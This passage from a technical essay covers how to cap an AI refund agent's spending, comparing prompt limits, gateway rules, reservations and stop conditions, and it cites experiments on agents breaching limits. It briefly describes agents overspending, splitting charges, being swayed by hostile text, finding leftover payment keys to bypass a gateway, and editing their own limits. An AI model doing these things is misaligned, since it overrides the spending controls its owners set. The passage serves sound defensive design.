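The best models break some limits only rarely. Across all the rules with numerical thresholds in the simulated economies, GPT-5.4 broke 3.5% and GLM-5 broke 2.7%. Neither broke the position limit when a manager or client pressed them to. When the target for labour costs fell so low that only an illegal wage could meet it, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still paid the legal minimum in every period. Newer models may well do better.

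The ten perfect scores in the purchasing experiment are also impressive, but they come from at most 25 trials per condition. Even 25 successes in a row are compatible with a breach rate of about 11%, by the calculation above.

A second reason to doubt the case for outside checks is that they don't always help. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four hand-written checks in front of an airline agent's tools. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the test with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. But nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. A check on baggage was right in only two of 42 cases.

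Reddy and colleagues conclude that a check of this kind helps only under certain conditions:

- Software can decide the rule from recorded facts and the details of the call.
- The tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden action without complaint.
- The work actually tempts the agent to break the rule.

On the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Adding checks made no clear difference there. Successful runs went from 40 to 37 out of 64, and most of that drop came from a mistake in one check. On another benchmark, the added check blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

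This seems to conflict with the 4.5-fold reduction that Yu and colleagues found on retail tasks. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues counted every breach of the written policy, whereas Reddy and colleagues measured whether the task succeeded. An agent that changes an order without asking the customer first breaches the policy but can still end up with the right order.

The shop's maximum meets the first condition because the gateway records every refund. It probably meets the third too, since customers have a reason to push for refunds. The second depends on the payment provider. If the provider already refuses any refund above the price of the order, repeating that rule in the gateway adds little. But the provider is unlikely to know that the shop can afford only $20,000 in refunds a day.

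As far as this experiment shows, better models don't remove the need for the checks either. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the checks blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they haven't repeated it. They also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

For at least one airline task it almost certainly wouldn't have, because the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation. The model understands the rule but gets the facts wrong. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one run without them.

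A company can sometimes bound the breach rate in advance by measuring it for a fixed model that does the same work on inputs the company controls. An agent that reorders stock from an internal list is one example. If the rate is low and a breach would cost little, a limit in the prompt may be enough. The refund agent, however, reads whatever customers write, and some of them are determined to make it fail. A manager can't sign off on a breach rate that can move from 2% to 100% when the situation changes.

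### What changes when an agent knows its budget

A shop that enforces its maximum outside the agent still has to decide whether to state that maximum in the prompt. Managers tend to assume that employees who know the budget will spend more carefully, and the same could be true of an agent.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that had to repair short faulty programs within a token budget. On the main set of 136 tasks, a cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. The researchers varied separately whether software enforced the cap and whether the prompt mentioned it. As a placebo, they used a neutral sentence of similar length, which said that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

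| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Neutral sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap without mentioning it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task roughly twelvefold. Announcing the cap raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with the silent cap, but a neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, the researchers would have concluded that announcing the cap helps. Compared with the placebo, telling the agent its budget changed the rate by −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), or −4.2 points with a tighter cap. A countdown of the remaining tokens at every step did no better than a neutral message.

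The row with a stated but unenforced budget is also a direct test of a limit in the prompt. The prompt gave the agent a budget of 1,532 tokens, but the agent used an average of 9,281, about six times as many. When the prompt stated no budget, the average was only 9% higher.

Nabi and colleagues tested only small open models on short programming tasks, and an agent can't easily count its own tokens. They suggest that disclosure might work better for a quota the agent can count, such as a number of actions. Refunds are closer to that, because each tool call contains the refund amount, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure would be useless for the shop's dollar limit.

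A known budget helps with planning only if the agent can tell how much it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five leading models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repair and simulated warehouse management. They recorded each agent working without a budget, then replayed the recording step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that it couldn't finish within the budget.

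In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the correct warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the run.

The warehouse is the most relevant setting for a business because its budgets covered dollars, weeks and storage space. The actual amount still to be used fell inside the predicted range only 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. For dollars, projecting from the average spending so far was often about as accurate as asking the model, and a gateway can make that projection itself.

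The models' warnings still have some value. When Lin and colleagues stopped each run at the first prediction of failure, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, and the overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 points. It is therefore worth acting on an agent's report that it can't finish, but the absence of a warning doesn't mean the budget is sufficient.

### Telling the agent or keeping the limit secret

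Some vendors advise against telling the agent its limits at all. PolicyLayer's *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits* argues that an agent that knows it may spend £50,000 a day will treat the money as a budget to use, and that one that knows the limit per charge will split a £600 charge into two of £300. The company also warns that hostile text can lead an agent to abandon any rule it can read. Its gateway refuses calls that exceed the limit and returns a short message that leaves out the figure.

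PolicyLayer offers no data for these claims. Its point about hostile text is sound, but that is a reason to enforce the limit outside the agent. Once the gateway does so, an attacker gains little by persuading the model to ignore the limit. Splitting is a real problem, and a limit on the total per order catches it whether or not the agent knows the limit. The placebo-controlled trial doesn't support the idea that a stated budget becomes a target, since agents that read an unenforced budget spent slightly less than the others.

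The limit is also hard to keep secret. If the gateway refuses $600 and allows $500, the agent and the customer watching the conversation both learn roughly where the limit is. A customer with several orders can narrow it down further.

Keeping the limit from the agent can make service worse. When the customer with the $1,800 espresso machine writes in, an agent that doesn't know about the $500 limit may promise the full refund, attempt it and then have to retract the promise. An agent that knows the limit can pass the case to staff at once. Explaining a refusal may also help the agent recover. Reddy and colleagues think part of the gain from their checks may come from the reasons given in the refusals, although they haven't separated this from the effect of blocking the call. A reason isn't always enough, since in one of their airline tasks the agent ran into the same check repeatedly and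 failed all five runs.

The limit per order belongs in the prompt, with an instruction about what to do above it, because it affects how the agent should handle a single conversation. The shop can leave out the $20,000 daily maximum, because the agent can't plan around it in any one conversation. The figure would be useful mainly to a fraudster, who could ask the agent how much was left. When the gateway refuses a refund because of the daily maximum, the agent needs only a clear message, such as "Refunds are paused; tell the customer that staff will reply tomorrow."

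No published experiment has tested this division for limits in dollars. A shop could run its own trial by putting the limit in the prompt for half its conversations and a neutral sentence of the same length for the other half. After a few weeks, it could compare the number of refused calls, split refunds and broken promises. The gateway would enforce the same maximum in both halves, so the trial wouldn't expose the shop to a larger loss than the manager has approved.

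## A hard maximum enforced outside the agent

A limit in the prompt makes breaches rarer but doesn't rule them out. The shop's manager has approved a maximum of $20,000, so the gateway has to keep total refunds within it whatever the model outputs. Comparing two numbers is easy, but keeping the running total correct is harder when several refunds are in progress and some payments fail.

### One refund from request to payment

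Suppose the agent has paid out $18,900 in the past 24 hours and another $300 is on its way to customers. The model then produces the call "refund $40 on order 123", and the gateway processes it in seven steps.

1. Intercept the call. The agent can reach the payment provider only through the gateway, which identifies the agent by its credential and ignores any name the model wrote.
2. Read the amount. The gateway takes the amount from its own field in the call and converts it to a number in a known currency. If that fails, it refuses the call.
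3. Look up the total. Refunds paid and refunds in progress come to $19,200.
4. Reserve the money. Another $40 would make $19,240, which is within the maximum, so the gateway deducts $40 from the remaining limit before any money moves. The amount in progress rises to $340.
5. Allow or refuse. This call goes ahead. If the new total had exceeded $20,000, the gateway would have reserved nothing and returned a refusal.
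6. Execute. The gateway sends the refund to the payment provider, using a key that the agent never holds.
7. Settle. When the provider confirms the payment, the gateway moves the $40 from "in progress" to "paid".

Settling also corrects the reservation when the actual refund differs from the amount reserved. If the provider rejects the refund because the customer has closed the account, the gateway returns the $40 to the remaining limit. If the provider pays only $35, the gateway records $35 and releases the other $5.

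AWS sells a gateway of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the software intercepts every tool call passing through the gateway, checks it against the customer's rules before the tool runs, and logs the decision. Its rules make a good example because AWS publishes them in full, along with their limitations.

### A rule for one refund

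AWS writes these rules in Cedar, an open-source language for deciding who may do what. A rule for the shop's refund tool could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___pay_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, which here can be anyone the gateway has authenticated. The action is the refund tool, and the last line reads the amount from the tool call. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so no separate rule is needed to block a $600 refund. A rule that begins with "forbid" overrides all rules that permit the same request.

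This example is based on one in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* that contains a small mistake. The stated requirement is a refund of $500 or less, but the code checks for less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The shop allows single refunds up to and including $500, so it needs `<=` instead of `<`.

Units can cause much larger errors. In AWS's examples the amount is a whole number, so a shop that refunds $39.99 would have its tool count in cents. If the rule still said 500, the agent could refund no more than $5, and the shop would notice within minutes. The opposite mistake is worse. If the rule said 50,000 and the tool counted in dollars, the agent could make a single refund of $50,000, and nobody might notice until it did. The rule also needs a lower bound, because −500 is less than 500, and a negative refund could reduce the running total. The corrected last line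 is:

```
when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 50000 };
```

### How the daily total reaches the rule

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar returns the same decision for the same request, whatever came before it. This makes rules easy to audit, but the rule above would allow a $40 refund at any time of day, even after the agent had paid out $1 million. AWS offers two ways to take earlier activity into account.

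One is Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can count earlier tool calls or add up values from them. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows a rule for a bank's agent that blocks a transfer if it would bring the total for the past 12 hours above $50,000. The same rule with a 24-hour window and a $20,000 limit would look like the shop's hard maximum.

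The total covers only one session, so it isn't a hard maximum for the shop. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller attaches a session ID to each request, and a new session starts a new count. If the shop treated each conversation as a session, 200 customers would have 200 separate totals, and each could in principle receive $20,000. *Authoring temporal policies* warns against relying on a session limit as a hard limit when the caller controls the session ID, and the guide to writing Dogwood rules says the product can't enforce a daily cap across a customer's simultaneous sessions.

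The shop could put all its conversations into one long session, since AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lets the customer decide where a session begins and ends. But adding or updating a Dogwood rule ends active sessions, and the next one starts with an empty history. If an engineer corrected a rule at 3 p.m., after $15,000 of refunds, the agent could pay out another $20,000. Dogwood is better suited to limits within one conversation, such as requiring a fresh approval for each large refund.

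The other way is to fetch the total from outside. In AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a small program called an interceptor runs before the Cedar rule, looks up a user's country and writes it into the tool call, where the rule can read it. The shop's interceptor would write in the past 24 hours' refunds, and the rule would check that

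`context.input.total_24h + context.input.amount <= 2000000`

in cents. The interceptor has to overwrite any value already in that field, because otherwise the model could supply a total of zero. AWS recommends interceptors for decisions that depend on stored information. This design gives the shop one total for all conversations, but looking the total up isn't enough when several refunds arrive together.

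### Ten refunds at once

Suppose the total stands at $19,500 and the agent, working in ten conversations, requests ten refunds of $500 in the same second. Each check correctly reads the total as $19,500, adds $500, gets exactly $20,000 and passes. The shop pays out $5,000 and the total ends at $24,500.

The overshoot depends on how many actions can be in progress together. For *k* simultaneous actions of at most *a* each:

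- If the check adds the new amount to the old total, the overshoot is at most (*k* − 1) × *a*, which is $4,500 for ten refunds of $500.
- If the check asks only whether the old total is below the maximum, the overshoot can approach *k* × *a*, or $5,000.

The manager accepted a daily loss of $25,000 for a $20,000 maximum to allow for spending above the maximum. A stale total can also let spending exceed the maximum. If the gateway refreshed its total every five minutes and the agent could pay two $500 refunds a minute, the agent could pay out up to $5,000 between refreshes.

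InfoQ reports that AWS found a version of this trap in its own language. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. A rule that adds up responses, meaning completed transfers, counts a total of zero and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word, and a tester who waited for each transfer to finish before sending the next would see no difference.

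Reservations solve the problem for the shop's total, provided that checking and deducting are a single operation. Most databases can do this with one instruction. In cents, for a $500 refund:

```
UPDATE refund_limit
SET in_progress = in_progress + 50000
WHERE paid + in_progress + 50000 <= 2000000;
```

The database changes the row only if the condition holds, and it handles competing changes to the same row one after another. The first of the ten refunds brings the total to $20,000, and the other nine change nothing, so the gateway refuses them. To keep a rolling total, another program subtracts each payment from "paid" once the payment is 24 hours old. If that program runs late, the total stays too high for a while, which may block payments that should be allowed but won't let any exceed the maximum.

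With reservations, simultaneous refunds can't overshoot the hard maximum. The manager can then lower the accepted loss from $25,000 to $20,000, or keep it at $25,000 and raise the hard maximum to that amount.

### Evidence from running costs

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested reservations on agents' spending on models, but no published experiment has tested them on refunds. In the test, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call to the model cost 23 units, so the budget covered two calls but not three.

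In the version without a lock, each sub-agent checked the budget, called the model and recorded the cost afterwards. While one waited for its answer, the others checked the same unchanged budget. All three went ahead and spent 69 units in all 30 runs. Khan compared this version with three disciplined ones, one of them at two budget sizes, and none overspent in any run.

| Version | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
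|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock and reservation, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Lock and reservation, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

(The Rust version with a lock spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.)

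The 30 runs were nearly identical and Khan wrote the faulty code for the test, so the result shows how the fault works but not how often it occurs. Still, the mechanism is the same as with the ten refunds, and it appears whenever software checks a total first and records the spending later.

Khan's own contribution is the version with separate shares. It uses a feature of the programming language Rust that makes the compiler reject a program in which two sub-agents use the same budget, so a developer can't forget the lock. This helps prevent mistakes inside the program but doesn't make the cap stronger. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter enforced the budget just as well.

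The paper also collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents ran over budget, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days. Khan searched the projects' public problem reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and chose some projects because users had already complained about costs. The collection doesn't include agents on closed commercial platforms. It therefore shows that the same faults recur in independent projects, but not what share of agents overspend. Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before it cost a user money, but a collection of overruns would be very unlikely to include one.

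Other tools check only after each call. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an outside monitor that adds up an agent's tokens after every action and stops the agent once its budget is used up. In a test with a team of three agents on 50 research topics, the agents' shares never added up to more than the team's total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The token count is final only after a call, so the monitor can block the next call but can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget. Microsoft also says that spending can exceed its Foundry budgets by small amounts.

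Refunds avoid this weakness because the amount is already in the call.

### The price of reserving too much

When software can't calculate a call's cost in advance, it has to reserve an estimated amount, which must be high to be safe. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call turns out to cost. A company that prepays for 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to set aside about $3,000 to spend $500.

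Over-reservation also stops agents early. In a trial with a budget of 5 cents, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It had spent only 4.04 cents, but the remainder was less than the reservation for another call. In the test with three sub-agents, the locked version reserved 31 units for a call that used 23. The budget of 60 units would have covered two calls but not two reservations, so only one call ran. Once that call settled, 37 units were left, so a refused sub-agent could have reserved another call if it had tried again.

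If the software first has the model provider count the tokens, it reserves almost exactly the right amount, but each call takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds longer. Khan's method also fails for models that produce hidden reasoning, because providers bill for the reasoning tokens but the usual cap on answer length doesn't cover them. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit.

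A badly designed refund tool could cause the same problem for the shop. If the tool takes only an order number and works out the amount itself, the gateway can't read the amount from the call and has to reserve the full $500 every time. It would then reserve $5,000 for ten ordinary refunds in progress that total about $400. With $15,000 already paid, the gateway would refuse the next customer even though about $4,600 of the limit was free. The shop can avoid this by including the amount in the tool call.

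### Payments with an unknown outcome

Sometimes the gateway sends a refund request and the connection drops before the payment provider answers. The provider may have paid the refund, or the request may never have arrived.

Suppose this happens with a $400 refund. If the gateway assumes the payment failed, it takes the $400 off the shop's total and the agent tries again. The customer may then receive $800 while the total shows $400. With enough of these errors, real refunds could pass $20,000 without the gateway refusing any. If the gateway assumes the payment succeeded, the total won't be too low, but the customer may wait for money nobody has sent.

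*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents that stay active for long periods, records what it is about to do, sends the request, and then records the outcome. If it crashes after sending and has no confirmed result, it marks the action as "unknown". After restarting, it may query the provider for a receipt, if the provider supports this, but it doesn't simply resend the request.

The shop's gateway should do the same and leave the $400 reserved until it has an answer. It can also attach a unique reference to each refund. Many payment providers treat a second request with the same reference as a repeat and don't pay twice, so the gateway can safely resend the request to them. Developers often let reservations expire after a few minutes so that crashed programs don't tie up money, but a reservation for a payment whose outcome is unknown must not expire like this. If ten refunds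 of $500 were stuck, the agent would lose the use of a quarter of its daily limit, so a staff member needs a list of them and the provider's statement to check them against.

Zhang doesn't claim that the system can reverse what has already happened. If a refund went to the wrong person, the record helps staff find it, but they have to recover the money themselves.

### Where to put the cap

A gateway is one of several places where a company can cap what its agent does. These places differ in what they can count and who can raise the limit.

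| Place | What it can count | Who can change it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Steps, tokens and estimated running costs | The agent's developers | Other agents, and any code outside the framework |
| Gateway | Every tool call that passes through it, with its amount | Whoever administers the rules | Payments by another route |
| Model provider | Model use on the company's account | The account's administrators | Refunds, and other providers' charges |
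| Database constraint | Every refund entered in the database, by agents or staff | Database administrators | Payments that need no database entry |
| Card or bank | Money leaving the account | Authorised people at the company, through the bank | Which order or customer the money was for |
| Prefunded account | Money taken from the balance | Whoever can top it up | Harm other than lost money |

The agent framework, the software library developers use to build the agent, is the easiest place to enforce a hard maximum and usually the weakest. All eight frameworks that Ye and Tan compared could limit the number of steps, but the price of a step varies. When Khan tried to hold spending to about half a cent with step limits, the agent spent up to 14 times as much. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the limit.

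AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* acknowledges that checks in the agent's or the tools' code are more robust than instructions to the model, but objects that a company with many tools ends up with rules scattered across them, which makes the rules hard to audit. This matters little for a shop with one refund tool, where a check in that tool's code, using the same database total, would work about as well as a gateway. Scattered rules are a bigger problem when the agent can also issue vouchers and store credit, because all of them have to count towards the same $20,000.

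Buyers should also ask which gateway features they are getting. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) announces limits on each user's requests per minute, which don't cap the total.

For a company that uses only one model provider, Khan considers the provider's own cap the best way to limit running costs, because the company's code can't bypass it. The cap can't limit the shop's refunds, though, because the provider has no record of them.

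Unlike the other methods, a prefunded account requires no calculation. The shop keeps $20,000 in an account used only for refunds, and payments stop when the money is gone. Khan cites a service called ATXP that does this for agents' online purchases and rejects requests when the agent's wallet is empty. The limit holds even if the gateway has a bug or someone steals the payment key.

The maximum holds only if the account can run out of money. Many payment providers take refunds from the same balance that receives the day's sales, so every sale adds to what the agent can pay out. Automatic top-ups and overdrafts have the same effect. Staff should also top the account up *to* $20,000 each day, not *by* $20,000, or unspent money from quiet days will raise the maximum.

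The shop could use both, with a gateway that stops at $20,000 and an account that holds $22,000. The gateway handles ordinary cases because it can count per order and per customer and return the reason for a refusal. If it fails, the shop can lose at most $22,000 before the next top-up. The two ceilings should have different administrators, so that one mistaken change or one stolen password can't raise both.

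### How an outside limit fails

Enforcing the maximum outside the agent is worthwhile only if the outside check caps the loss, which it may fail to do in several ways.

The agent may be able to move money without going through the gateway. AWS's enforcement covers tool calls that go through the gateway, and Akto, a security vendor whose software runs on that gateway, warns that anyone with permission to call a tool directly can bypass it. When a shop adds a gateway to an agent it already runs, the old payment key can easily be left in the agent's settings, and an agent that can run code may find it after the gateway refuses a call. The shop should cancel the old key, give the new one only to the gateway, and then check that a refund attempted from the agent's own environment without the gateway fails.

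Some routes are harder to notice. AWS's session-based rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in a different AWS account or region. If the company's own software sits between two AWS components, someone has to program it to pass on a token that links the calls.

Someone, or the agent itself, may also change the rule. An administrator can change a Cedar rule with one request to AWS, without reinstalling any software. This is useful in an emergency, but anyone with a credential that permits that request can also raise the $500 limit. The refund agent must not hold such a credential, and neither should another agent that maintains the shop's software.

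People can loosen a limit by accident when they edit a rule. In an example from AWS, a rule for bulk discounts excludes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but it lets through an order of 73 limited-edition units that the old rule blocked. AWS's analysis software compares the two versions mathematically and reports that the new one is more permissive. According to InfoQ, the analysis doesn't work for Dogwood's rules about past actions, so a person has to check any change to a running total by hand.

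A rule can also be in place without blocking anything. AWS recommends starting in a mode that logs every decision but refuses nothing, so that a company can see how its rules would behave. If nobody then switches to enforcement, the log will show refunds as refused even though they were paid. The shop should therefore test its limits on the live system and check the payment account as well as the log.

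Finally, the check may misread the amount. In Google's demonstration of August 2026, a customer with a $149 order asks for $10,000, and the sample rule matches text instead of reading the amount as a number. That is enough for a demonstration, but such a rule covers only the spellings its writer thought of. The same sum can arrive as "10,000", "10000.00" or "1e4", and a request for $9,000 may contain none of the forbidden characters. If software first converts the amount to a number, every spelling of $10,000 has the same value, and a comparison with $500 also catches $9,000.

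The gateway also has to check the currency, because a refund of 500 British pounds is worth more than one of 500 US dollars. Some payment tools refund the whole order if the call omits the amount, so the gateway has to refuse any call without one. It should also pass on the exact amount it checked, or the tool might pay a different one.

Even a correctly read amount can be too high for the order. The shop's $500 limit would stop the $10,000 refund but allow a $400 refund on the $149 order. AWS distinguishes between facts about the user, which come from a signed credential that the model can't alter, and the details of the tool call, which the model writes. Because the model writes both the amount and the order number, the gateway should look up the order's price itself, rather than trust a price the model copied into the call, and refuse any refund above it.

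If the shop has closed these gaps, the third premise of the argument for outside checks holds for its refunds. The gateway can still pay the wrong customers, but it can't pay out more than $20,000 in 24 hours. The premise holds less strictly for running costs, because the last call can cost more than estimated.

### Failing closed and failing open

The database that holds the total will sometimes be unavailable. Until it is back, the gateway can either refuse all refunds (fail closed) or allow them (fail open).

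The shop's refunds average about $330 an hour, so keeping the gateway closed during a two-hour outage would delay about $660 of payments. If the gateway stayed open, an agent that can pay two $500 refunds a minute could pay out $120,000 in that time. If an outage removed the limit, an attacker might also cause one by flooding the database with requests.

A company that can't accept delays can set aside a small emergency allowance. The shop could reserve $1,000 of the day's $20,000 and use a simple backup counter to keep refunds within that amount while the main database is down. At the average rate, $1,000 covers about three hours of refunds, and the maximum still holds because the reserve already counts towards it.

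When no rule applies to a call, Cedar refuses it. AgentField, a platform on which agents can call one another's functions, allows it for compatibility with earlier versions. If the refund tool's name is misspelled in a rule, the tool stops working under Cedar and someone complains. Under AgentField, the rule meant to limit refunds never applies, and the agent keeps working normally.

Missing data can also cause a system that denies by default to allow a request it should refuse. In AWS's demonstration, the interceptor looks up each user's country and writes "UNKNOWN" when it can't find the user in its table. A rule that forbids access only to users in the EU then lets that person through, even if they are in Paris. The shop would make the same mistake if its interceptor wrote a total of zero when the database didn't respond. The interceptor should return an error instead, so that the gateway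 refuses the refund.

### After a refusal

A refusal ends one tool call but not the agent's work. The model may then request the same refund, request a smaller one, or call a different tool that has the same effect. The ledger agent's 15,000 calls began with a failure message of this kind.

Repeated requests can do harm even if the gateway refuses all of them. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a refused call counts towards a Dogwood total. The guide to writing rules says it does, but the reference page says only authorised calls enter the history as requests. Suppose all customers share one total, the shop has paid $19,700, and an agent requests the same $500 refund five times. If refused calls counted, the total would rise to $22,200, and nobody else could get even a $10 refund until those calls dropped out of the window. A shared total should therefore count only money the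 shop has paid or reserved.

Refused calls are worth counting separately because their pattern can suggest what caused them. Requests for $500, $400 and $300 on an order worth $149 suggest that someone is trying to find the limit, while five identical requests suggest that the agent is stuck. AWS records the details of refused calls, and its examples for Dogwood include a rule that blocks an action after an earlier denial. The shop could have the gateway stop accepting refund calls for an order after three refusals and pass the conversation to staff.

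After the gateway refuses a refund, the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way, because the gateway doesn't check the agent's messages. The maximum has stopped the payment, but the customer has a written promise from the shop. The shop can have ordinary software send the confirmation once the payment has settled, and instruct the agent to promise nothing before then.

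## Stop conditions and the people who own them

After three refusals on one order, the shop's gateway passes that conversation to staff. Some events require halting the agent altogether, and a stop condition is a rule, set in advance, that does this when a specified event occurs. Without one, somebody has to decide during the incident whether to halt the agent, with incomplete information and customers waiting.

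### Six reasons to stop

| Stop condition | Signal for the refund agent | Can software detect it without trusting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reached | A refund would take the 24-hour total above $20,000 | Yes, from the gateway's total |
| No progress | Ten tool calls in one conversation without a refund or a handover to staff | Mostly, from the log of calls |
| Repeated errors | Five payments in a row fail | Yes, from the payment provider's replies |
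| Outside event | A supplier recalls a product, or someone steals a password | Only if another system reports it |
| Authority expired | The end date on the signed limit has passed | Yes, from the gateway's clock |
| Owner unreachable | Nobody answers a flag within an hour | Yes, from the owner's login |

The hard maximum needs its own stop condition because refusing one refund doesn't prevent later ones. When the 24-hour total is $19,980, the gateway refuses a $40 refund but would still allow one for $20, and it can allow more as older payments leave the 24-hour window. A fraudster could keep the total near the maximum for a week and collect up to $140,000, even with the limit working correctly every day. In the shop, the first refusal at the daily maximum therefore stops all refunds until the limit owner restarts them.

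Lack of progress is harder to define. Camunda's documentation for an unreleased version lists several signs: the agent stays in one state far longer than usual, repeats a tool call with similar inputs, uses more and more tokens without reaching an answer, or takes much longer than on comparable runs. None of these proves that an agent is stuck, so Camunda advises considering them together. Software can detect all of these signs from its own logs. The agent's own opinion is a poor substitute, because the models in the BAGEN experiments usually predicted success even on runs that were failing.

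A simpler method is to limit the number of attempts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that fills in security questionnaires for the company Cyber Sierra. A language model and a set of numerical measures each score the agent's draft. If the draft hasn't passed both checks within three attempts, the software ends the run.

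A low threshold for repeated errors keeps the bill small. Stopping the ledger agent after five failures would have kept its bill to about $170 instead of $50,000, even if every failed attempt had set off ten paid calls.

People often learn of outside events before the agent does, so the agent also needs a manual stop. Anyone on the shop's staff may use it, but only the limit owner or a deputy may restart the agent. A mistaken stop delays about $330 of refunds an hour, which does much less harm than making an employee who suspects fraud wait for permission.

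An agent's authority expires at the end of the period its owner signed for. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, applies this to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a digital authorisation that specifies which records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

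If nobody answers a flag, IMDA advises denying further action by default. The shop sends the flag to the owner, then to the deputy after 30 minutes, and stops refunds after an hour without an answer. The gateway allows at most $1,000 in any quarter-hour, so the agent can pay out at most $5,000 in that hour, by paying $1,000 at the start and again every 15 minutes until the end. If a flag raised at $12,000 goes unanswered, refunds therefore stop at no more than $17,000. The shop doesn't need anyone on call overnight, because the worst result of a missed message is that customers wait until morning for refunds.

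### Work already under way

Suppose the shop has paid $19,700 and reserved $280 for seven more refunds when another $40 request triggers the stop. The gateway and the software around it then have to do four things:

1. Refuse new work. The gateway blocks refunds, vouchers and store credit. The agent may still look up orders and pass conversations to staff, unless someone suspects that an attacker controls it, in which case the gateway blocks all its tools.
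2. Finish or reverse the seven refunds.
3. Keep the state. The 24-hour total, the reservations, the open conversations and the log of calls must survive, so that staff can find the cause and the agent doesn't restart from zero.
4. Tell the customers whose requests are waiting.

One of the seven is the $40 refund on order 123. The shop's software records a refund in the accounting ledger and then sends the payment. Here the stop comes between the two steps, so the ledger shows a refund that the customer never received. An employee who relies on the ledger will tell her the money is on its way, and software that repeats the task after a restart will record a second refund, bringing the total to $80.

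The shop can prevent both mistakes by recording the refund as owed when the gateway approves it, and as paid only when the payment provider confirms it. If the stop comes between approval and confirmation, the ledger correctly shows that the shop owes her $40. Ordinary code then searches the provider's records for the refund's unique reference and completes the work without the agent.

| What the provider's records show | After a stop at the maximum | After a stop for suspected fraud |
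|---|---|---|
| The payment went out | Mark it as paid | Mark it as paid, and have staff review it |
| No payment | Pay it once, from the reservation | Hold it until a person decides |
| No answer yet | Keep the $40 reserved and ask again | Keep the $40 reserved and ask again |

The refund can safely be paid after a stop at the maximum because the reserved $40 is already included in the $19,980. If a person rejects a refund on hold, the software adds a reversing entry to the ledger and releases the reservation. It shouldn't delete the original entry, because investigators may need it.

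Customers whose requests are waiting need to know when someone will reply. A suitable message promises an answer without promising a refund: "We have your request for order 123. Refunds are paused, and a member of staff will reply by noon tomorrow." If the stop comes at 4:15 p.m. and staff return at 9 a.m., about 140 requests will build up at the usual rate. At two minutes each, they will take more than four and a half hours to handle, so the shop should decide beforehand who will do the work.

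### Ending a run or handing it over

Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for the software company's agent tools, describes limits on the money, tokens or working time a run can use. A run that exceeds one of these limits ends with a message that names the exact limit, the amount used and the setting that someone would have to change. The software also records that the budget ended the run, so nobody mistakes it for a completed one. Users can choose to continue after reaching a separate limit on the number of steps, but not after reaching the budget, because Docker regards it as a ceiling that someone set deliberately. Raising it means editing the configuration.

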